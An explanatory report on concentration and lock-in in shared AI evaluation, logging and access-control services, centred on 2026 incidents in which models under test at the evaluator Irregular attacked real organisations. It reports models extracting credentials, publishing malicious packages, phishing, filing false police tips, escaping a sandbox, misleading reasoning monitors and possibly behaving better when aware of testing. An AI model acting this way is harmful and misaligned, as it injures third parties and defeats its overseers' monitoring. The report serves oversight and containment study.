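# Concentration risk and lock-in in shared AI evaluation, logging and access-control services

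## What the shared services do and how few firms provide them

An AI evaluation, logging or access-control service is shared when several AI developers, or many users of AI, rely on it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Logging means recording requests, outputs and actions so that somebody can examine them later. Access control means checking who or what is making a request and deciding whether it may reach a model or a feature.

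Sharing saves money, since ten developers need not each build the same test, and it makes results comparable. It also creates risks of concentration and lock-in. Concentration is the share of activity that passes through the largest few suppliers, and when it is high, one fault can affect many customers at once. Lock-in means that customers stay with a supplier or standard, even when a better one exists, because leaving costs too much or because they need to match everyone else. How serious either risk is depends first on how many suppliers there are, and the evidence on that is patchy.

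### One model, from test to request

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the role of each service. It is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the first that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework.

Testing of GPT-6 Astra began before its release, and OpenAI's own tests used outside work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Dyno Therapeutics developed one of the biology tests, Velocity Bio supplied unpublished laboratory data for another, and the cyber tests included four public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring). Outside evaluators (organisations other than the developer that design, run or review evaluations) also tested the model. Gray Swan, which builds tools for automated attacks on AI systems, tested indirect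 prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Across 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested biological capabilities, partly on a version of Astra without the usual refusals in biology. Irregular tested hacking ability. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and the evaluator Apollo Research also ran tests.

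Access control matters most when a customer wants more than the ordinary product. OpenAI now relies less on restricting its models' cybersecurity capabilities and more on verifying who gets the sensitive ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Certain models refuse fewer requests from vetted users. OpenAI's help pages say that an individual applicant needs a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key before the identity check can start. Biometric Update reports that an outside company, Persona, runs this check, which includes a government identity document.

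Organisations take a separate route, in which an owner switches on the approved tier for a named project. Each request must then carry that project's key, the name of an approved model and a setting for the tier. If any of these is wrong, even a fully approved customer can get an error message or the standard refusals. Any control of this kind also needs a rule for what happens when it breaks. It can fail open, which lets requests through, or fail closed, which blocks them.

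Logging starts once the model is in use. OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool use for outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour, with a system that parallels its internal one. Tool use means the model acting through other software, such as a browser. In this case the developer supplies the service itself. A business may also route its staff's requests through a gateway, which is software between users and models that directs requests, holds credentials, applies limits and often keeps logs. A single product can therefore handle both logging and access control.

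### Why the work gathers on a few suppliers

The cost of writing a good test stays mostly the same however many customers share it. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write up laboratory procedures they had used themselves. The final set had 52 procedures with three questions on each, and 12 more experts answered the questions to give a human baseline. OpenAI already thinks this test may be approaching saturation, the point past which a test no longer separates better models from worse ones, and is considering retiring it. Whoever pays for such a test may therefore have little time to earn the money back. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $1 million to build and $10,000 to run on each customer's model. The cost per customer is $1,010,000 with one customer and $110,000 with ten, so an evaluator with ten customers can charge less than a newcomer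 with one and still cover its costs.

Running costs matter too, though probably less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent (an AI system that acts over many steps) through eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees, and the cost of all 242 runs in its data at about $46,000. A single pass of one software benchmark cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) says costs like these have shut out academic groups and led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital to test many models. That is plausible for a university group that wants to test dozens of models repeatedly, but $46,000 would not stop a well-funded company, so running costs can't be the main reason so few organisations test frontier models before release.

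The need for expertise and access also helps explain why there are so few providers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier evaluations as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access. It also notes that assessors may need deep access to interpret a model's behaviour reliably, and that this access may raise security concerns for developers. In a biology evaluation, for example, the evaluator needs people who can judge answers about pathogens, and the developer has to trust those people with a model that does not refuse to give such answers, so there cannot be many suitable teams.

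Frontier companies also largely control who tests their models, what the tests assess and what the public learns, because they hold the data, logs and model access that evaluations require, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators test checkpoints (saved copies of a model) through the same sort of interface that other software uses, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Government evaluators depend on developers too. UK AISI was unable to test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, well enough to verify them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Newcomers presumably face a circular problem, because developers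 want evaluators with a record of careful work on unreleased models, which only developers can supply.

There is also demand for comparable results. Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent is hard to interpret without the 27.0 per cent for Sol on the same attacks. Each additional model tested makes the earlier scores more informative. This is a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it. It also creates a switching cost, which is whatever a customer must spend or give up to change supplier. A developer that moves to a rival's test can no longer compare its new results with its own past scores.

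Interoperability, the ability to combine different suppliers' services or move between them through common formats and interfaces, lowers that cost. Security keys are largely interoperable. OpenAI arranged special prices on keys from one maker, Yubico, but supports other keys compatible with the FIDO login standard, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. For outside evaluation, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little consensus on protocols, scope or how to disclose results. Comparable results therefore tend to come from using one supplier's test, though a common standard could make results comparable across several suppliers.

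### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest firms, often the largest four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every firm. One squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The result ranges from nearly zero, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly. The index squares market shares to give large firms extra weight.

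| Market shares (%) | Largest firm | Four largest firms | Sum of squares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25% | 100% | 625 + 625 + 625 + 625 | 2,500 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 100% | 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 | 5,200 |

The four-firm share is the same for both markets, although most customers would find them very different. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. That number is four for the even market and about 1.9 for the lopsided one, so by this measure the lopsided market is slightly more concentrated than a market split evenly between two firms.

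Some researchers use fractions instead of percentages, which turns the two results into 0.25 and 0.52. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses that scale in a simulated AI market, partly to study what happens when commercial interests capture an evaluator. When simple rules drove the simulated actors, concentration rose by 0.041 (410 points on the larger scale), but the result was statistically weak. When language models drove them, it fell by 0.029, in only two runs. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear even in the simulation, and neither number comes from a real market.

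The index also depends heavily on how the market is defined. Three evaluators of equal size give an index of about 3,333. But if one tests only prompt injection, another only biology and the third only hacking, and none could readily take over another's work, then a developer unhappy with its biology evaluator faces a monopoly, with an index of 10,000. Astra's outside tests were divided roughly this way among Gray Swan, SecureBio and Irregular, though this doesn't show that any of them is the only firm able to do its part.

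### What market shares miss

Market shares cover the firms that customers deal with directly, but not what those firms depend on. For example, Inspect is a software framework from UK AISI for writing and running evaluations. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, uses Inspect to implement its benchmarks and uses Inspect's logs to calculate the cost of each run. Inspect is free, so it would not appear in a table of market shares by revenue.

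If four evaluators each have a quarter of the market, the index is 2,500. If three of them run their tests in the same framework and the fourth uses another, the frameworks' shares are 75 and 25 per cent, and the index calculated by framework is 6,250. A scoring error in the more popular framework would distort the results of all three evaluators that use it, and a developer comparing those results would mistake their agreement for confirmation. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or method. If all four evaluators used the framework, it would be a single point of failure, which is a component whose failure stops or compromises everything that depends on it.

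The number of participants in a joint evaluation can similarly be much larger than the number of organisations that ran any models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built tasks and tools and translated and annotated test data. The published record doesn't show it running any models, though it may have been able to repeat the tests alone. Adan and colleagues suggest looking at who controls the computing power, access to the models, test data, tools and funding that an evaluation needs.

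### What is known about each layer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes evaluation as a growing field that still consists of a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Four of those six tested Astra. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight* that Irregular was also an evaluation partner of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, including in the 2026 tests that reached three organisations' live systems by mistake. This overlap is decent evidence that the large developers draw on one small pool of evaluators. Calculating market shares would require data on revenues, contracts or numbers of tests, and without them any concentration index for frontier evaluation would be a guess.

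Less is known about logging. Market figures omit developers that monitor their own models, because these developers don't buy the service, even though records about a great many customers may collect in one place. Customer-side gateways and logging tools form an ordinary market, but companies usually don't disclose which gateway they use, and a tool's popularity among programmers is a poor guide to how much traffic passes through it. This layer may well become more shared. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that as agents from different organisations begin to deal with each other, the available controls move beyond the deploying organisation's reach and towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

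In access control, OpenAI relies on a single named company, Persona, for individual identity checks, but accepts security keys from several makers. One customer's choice doesn't show what share of all AI developers' identity checks goes through Persona.

Figures for chips, cloud computing and AI models are easier to find, but a firm's share of cloud computing does not show who tests models or checks identities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment backed by many governments, discussed concentration in models and cloud computing and found "little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI" as of January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats reliance on a small number of models as a source of single points of failure, since a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. It adds that separately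 developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. These findings about models do not automatically apply to evaluators, logs or access checks. Similarly, though, two evaluators with different owners may overlook the same flaw if they use the same tasks, tools or methods.

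## One testing firm and four laboratories: the Irregular incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests at one evaluator, Irregular. The test environments had live internet access, although the models had been told they had none. This is a clear case of common-cause failure, because one supplier's mistake affected four competing developers.

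Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The firm has since raised $80 million. Bloomberg reported that Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, has praised the firm's "unprecedented access" to the frontier laboratories.

### How the environments came to be open

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides a piece of information, the flag, on a machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The exercises are supposed to run in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside and filled with fictional companies and networks. To measure what the underlying model can do, developers supply a version without the filters that normally block hacking requests, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone else.

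Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told its Claude models that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account of its own case. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Calcalist. Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later said at a Bloomberg event that a misunderstanding had left these particular tests without their intended isolation.

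Nobody has published which setting was wrong, who was responsible for it or what the two sides thought they had agreed. Irregular sometimes wants its tests to have controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A setting meant for one kind of test and left on for another would fit Lahav's description, but this is a guess.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which an open internet connection and a company name that matched a real domain led a model to attack a stranger's website. The model had to help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name, and their check missed the real domain, which was little known. The instructions gave the model both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In most runs (a run is one attempt by a model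 at one exercise), the model stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, it attacked the real domain instead, extracted credentials and reached a production database.

In another Anthropic case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a separate Anthropic case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. The techniques were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

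OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was a separate incident. According to OpenAI, it came from an internal evaluation in which the only permitted network access was a route for installing software packages. The models found and combined vulnerabilities to get out, whereas the models in Irregular's tests had nothing to break out of. Some coverage blurred this difference. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* described agents that "escaped" from Irregular's environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that Anthropic's models did not escape. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, treats the cases separately.

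### From the January run to the November explanation

The faulty tests began months before anyone noticed, and the public learned of them in stages. The timeline below draws partly on two later Anthropic posts, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (both 2026), and on Constantin's report about Google's case, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

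| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of the intrusions that Anthropic will disclose in July take place | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Constantin |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face breach | Anthropic |
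| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own records and halts its cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts to contact the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its case | OpenAI |
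| First week of August | Meta confirms that its model was involved | Martin |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether the fault affected other clients | Martin |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its findings | Irregular |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes requirements for evaluators | Anthropic |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident | Anthropic |
| 18 September | News breaks that Google has confirmed its three intrusions | Constantin |
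| 3 November | Lahav blames human error and time pressure | Bloomberg |

OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records, which revealed a fault at Irregular that had also affected OpenAI. Without that disclosure, the open environments might have kept running.

Lahav said in November that the fix was very straightforward and took less than a day, which is probably true. But if the January run and the later ones shared one misconfiguration, the fault went unnoticed for about six months, and that delay matters much more than the repair time.

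### What Anthropic's review found and missed

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

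Spot checks are likely to miss events this rare. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those 141,006 records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic has said that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but otherwise generally ran automated reviews afterwards on a sample of transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did).

Anthropic used an AI agent to speed up the July search, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The missing set contained the January incident, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

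Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has found the worst cases, but a reviewer that relies on the model's own account of events can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation. The large scan did catch that incident.

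Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In September it withdrew much of that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

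Irregular believes its main incident shows nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model. That may be right about capabilities, since the targeted site was poorly secured, but Anthropic's later evidence suggests otherwise about behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. The misconfiguration therefore explains how the models reached real systems, but only partly explains why they attacked them.

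An independent account from METR may settle some of this. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff, and allows staff to share confidential information. The initial eight-week term would end in early November if it began around the time Anthropic announced the agreement, but the two sides can extend it.

METR's findings on the incidents do not appear to be public yet, and two other METR publications are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. A METR report of 5 November is about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and is separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR (2026) said an initial scan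 had given it no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own tests.

### What sharing does to the odds

Sharing an evaluator may make this kind of failure more likely, or it may only make the failure affect every laboratory at once. Suppose that any test environment has a 5 per cent chance of a serious misconfiguration in a given year. This figure is invented, and nobody has published a real rate. Four laboratories can each use a separate environment, with independent failures, or they can all share one.

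With separate environments, the chance that all four stay sound is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is 18.5 per cent. The chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. With one shared environment, a failure affects all four laboratories at once.

| Laboratories affected | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 95% |
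| One | 17.1% | 0% |
| Two | 1.4% | 0% |
| Three | 0.05% | 0% |
| Four | 0.0006% | 5% |

Sharing makes a year with no failures more likely, but it also makes failure at all four laboratories 8,000 times as likely. The expected number of affected laboratories is 0.2 in both cases (4 × 0.05 with separate environments, 0.05 × 4 with a shared one). If each affected laboratory causes the same amount of harm regardless of what happens to the others, sharing does not change the expected harm.

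The case against sharing therefore depends on simultaneous failures costing more than the same number of separate ones. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the number of laboratories affected, so that one costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and four cost 16. The expected cost is then 0.23 units with separate environments and 0.8 with a shared one, about three and a half times as much. But sharing reduces some costs. If each broken environment needs one repair, the expected number of repairs is 0.2 with separate environments and 0.05 with a shared one.

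A shared firm may also be better at the job. If its chance of misconfiguration is 1 per cent instead of 5, the expected number of affected laboratories falls to 0.04. Even if harm rises with the square of the number of laboratories affected at once, the shared firm does better, with an expected harm of 0.16 units compared with 0.23 for separate firms. On that measure, the shared firm is preferable as long as its chance of misconfiguration is below about 1.4 per cent, which makes it about three and a half times as reliable as the separate ones.

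Assuming independence makes the separate environments look safer than they are. If a tenth of each environment's failures came from a cause shared by all four, such as a faulty tool or a bad habit in writing prompts, the chance of all four failing together would be at least 0.5 per cent, or 800 times the figure in the table.

Sharing an environment can also help laboratories find faults sooner. If each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance per month of noticing a fault in the environment it uses, a laboratory with its own environment takes ten months on average to notice it. If four laboratories share an environment and look independently, the chance that at least one notices the fault is 34 per cent per month, and the average wait falls to about three months. This only helps if the laboratory that notices tells the supplier and the supplier tells the others.

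In the Irregular case there were some reasons for the costs to grow faster than the number of laboratories. Because clients shared a scenario, one bad choice of name led different developers' models to attack the same real domain, and one outside organisation suffered repeated intrusions. The incidents also looked at first like independent evidence, but a reader who counted four separate warnings in August and September was counting one fault several times. Constantin notes that four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, while one misconfigured environment is better evidence of how companies manage their suppliers. Other costs, such as the credentials that models took from particular companies, simply add up. Nobody has estimated any of these costs, and the squared rule probably overstates them.

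### Who told whom

On the public record, Anthropic was the only one of the four clients to find the fault by looking, and it told Irregular, which notified the other three within days. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic had reported the fault. Meta said it learned of its incident only when Irregular notified it. According to Constantin, Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, which would include Google.

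Outsiders waited longer, with fifty days passing between Anthropic's disclosure and the news about Google. During that time, Martin asked Irregular whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". ITPro had already pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, but that did not prove that Google's models had been involved. If Irregular did tell all the developers in late July, it knew about Google when it declined to answer.

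That silence can be defended, because a supplier that discloses its clients' incidents before they have investigated may break its contracts and get facts wrong, and clients who expect early disclosure will share less with it. Irregular said it had timed its August findings to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation in September appears to contradict this. The silence left people outside the arrangement unable to tell in August whether the problem was over or how large it had been. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves.

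Irregular's findings drew sharp criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular had argued that the disclosures were not materially separate incidents, because the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also complained that the post gave no dates and no criteria for outsiders to verify the improvements. Anthropic's account supports his main point, since its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and had the open internet connection in common.

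One remedy is to widen the incident clauses in customers' contracts. A commentary in SC Media argues that most of these clauses cover only the customer's own engagement, for example if a test exposes the customer's data. It suggests that an evaluator should also have to notify any customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. For each run, the evaluator would keep a dated record of the software version, network policy, targets and safeguards, so that a customer could ask which of its past runs the fault had affected. This looks like the most useful of the proposals, because the evaluator could answer from its records instead of reconstructing events. Reconstruction can miss affected runs, as Anthropic's first search did even though the company had years of computing expertise and its own transcripts.

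### Testing after the incidents

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted internal ones but kept external tests of unreleased models on hold for longer, announcing on 31 August that they were resuming. Irregular paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's case. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process.

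That last step protected every client at once, but it also made all their tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios lose their purpose without internet access. If so, results from before and after the cut-off may not be comparable, and several developers will have the same gap in their evidence. A developer with a second evaluator could at least have compared the two evaluators' results.

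Anthropic's new requirements apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and the requirements add others:

- Isolation. Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the interface that supplies the model, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. A test that needs the internet requires a separate judgement about whether Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.
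- Validation. Before a run, the evaluator has the model try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- Scope. Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It phrases them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoids claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
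- Monitoring. A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The rule about phrasing deserves attention because it takes almost no effort to follow. A false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while an instruction still applies if the sandbox fails. Live monitoring would probably also have helped, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which leaves plenty of time to step in. Anthropic's tests suggest that its new live monitors would reliably catch such behaviour.

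The published list doesn't include a duty to warn an evaluator's other clients. OpenAI came closer by promising clearer processes for notifying others about incidents. Irregular's own remedies include clearer documentation of each test's setup, more manual review, repeated checks on invented company names and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans a white paper on good practice. Woodward pointed out that repeated name checks would help only if the real domain had appeared after the engineers designed the test, and Irregular's account doesn't make clear whether it had.

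OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue to work with Irregular, Globes reported. The firm is also among the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra. The labs may be locked in, given how few teams can do the work, but they could equally have stayed because they reasonably expect a firm that has just failed publicly to be careful now. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Whether concentration was the cause

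Concentration explains how far the fault spread. If each of the four laboratories had used a different, unrelated evaluator, a wrong setting at one evaluator would presumably have exposed only one laboratory's models. Concentration does much less to explain why the error happened and why it lasted.

Lahav attributes the mistake to human error and time pressure. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on several models. Concentration might add to that pressure if one firm has to meet several large clients' release schedules at once. But a developer in a hurry could put the same pressure on any evaluator, and Irregular has not published its workload.

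The fault lasted because neither side checked for it. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also says that both it and Irregular could have done more. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, so it could have found them months earlier. Perhaps each laboratory assumed that a specialist firm trusted by its rivals must have the basics right, though none of the four has said so. If they did, that would be a real drawback of sharing a testing firm.

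Environments without a shared supplier fail as well. The Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own test. When Anthropic checked its internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that its models had used, though none of this compromised outside systems. *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, an izvestia.kiev.ua article relaying a Bloomberg report, later described another case. During a test on random websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false witness tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted 20 applications for US visas. The test banned purchases and new accounts but did not properly limit form submissions. Anthropic discovered what the model had submitted only in late September. This second-hand account does not mention Irregular.

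The most useful comparison is with UK AISI. In a cyber evaluation that started on 25 July, it deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another laboratory's models. Martin reports that Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities, slipped harmful code into a real software project and targeted developers with phishing emails.

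So similar behaviour appeared in an environment that worked as intended, which suggests that Irregular's mistake was not the whole problem. UK AISI also handled the activity quite differently. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. By 4 August the institute had published a technical report with the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection. The Record reports that the institute's investigation found no harm. UK AISI also serves several developers, so its much faster detection can't be due to less sharing.

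Newer models behaved better, but how reassuring this is remains uncertain too. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what a model would do on real systems.

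Splitting the work among more evaluators would have limited the spread of Irregular's error, but it would also have left more environments to check and no single fix for all of them. It would not have prevented mistakes the developers had in common. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were both told they had no internet access during these tests, and neither company had made sure that this was true.

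## A test that everyone reported: SWE-bench Verified

Irregular's clients shared a testing firm, but laboratories can also come to depend on a free test. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming problems, and after its release in 2024, scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. No contract required laboratories to use it, so if they were locked in, it was because they needed to report the same benchmark as everyone else.

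### From bug report to score

Each problem comes from a real fault or missing feature in open-source software. Somebody reported it as an "issue" on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and somebody else wrote a patch (a change to the code) and tests to check it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a function in the algebra library SymPy that crashed on the expression (2x)/(x − 1).

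The model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the repair, but not the tests or the human patch. After the model submits its own patch, the evaluator runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should now pass. For the SymPy problem, these tests check that the function returns the right expression. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

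Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that reviewers expected about nine in ten of the repairs to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of all the repairs come from one project, the web framework Django.

"Verified" refers to a screening in which OpenAI and the creators of the original 2023 SWE-bench had 93 software developers check 1,699 of its problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers checked each problem, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3 per cent of the problems. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 33.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 16 per cent on the original. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from choosing easier ones. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help judge how far its models could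 act autonomously, so understating their ability was also a safety problem.

### What a missing score costs

The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that SWE-bench was one of the benchmarks that laboratories love to list in their releases. A comparison table that R&D World (2026) published in June has SWE-bench Verified scores for four Claude models, from 88.6 to 95.5 per cent, but "NA" for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, which had stopped listing the benchmark. Readers therefore can't use those scores to compare GPT-5.5 with the Claude models.

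But the scores were never as comparable as they looked. During the test, a model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools for reading and editing files. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3 per cent with one scaffold and 70.2 with another. DeepSeek reported 57.6 per cent for one of its models, which scored 33 per cent with the tools of Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Denain's report. The number of problems also varied. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs 484 of the 500 because the rest do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

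### Why the first mover loses

A simple model of the network effect treats a test's value to a laboratory as the test's quality plus the number of laboratories using it. Suppose ten laboratories use an old test with a quality of 3, and a new test has a quality of 5. Each laboratory gets a value of 13 if all ten stay on the old test and 15 if all ten move, but a laboratory that moves alone gets only 6.

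| Laboratories already on the new test | Value of staying | Value of moving | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 5 + 1 = 6 | No |
| 3 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | No |
| 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Yes |
| 9 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Yes |

A laboratory benefits from moving if it is the fifth to do so, but not if it is the fourth. If each laboratory considers only where the others are today, none will move first, and all ten will miss an outcome they would prefer.

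Whether the ten laboratories get stuck depends on what they know and expect, and the classic papers on network effects make different assumptions about this. In Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), consumers choose among competing firms' products in a single period, based on how large they expect each network to be. Several outcomes can then be self-fulfilling. For the laboratories, this means that each does better by staying if it expects the others to stay (13 against 6), and by moving if it expects the others to move (15 against 4).

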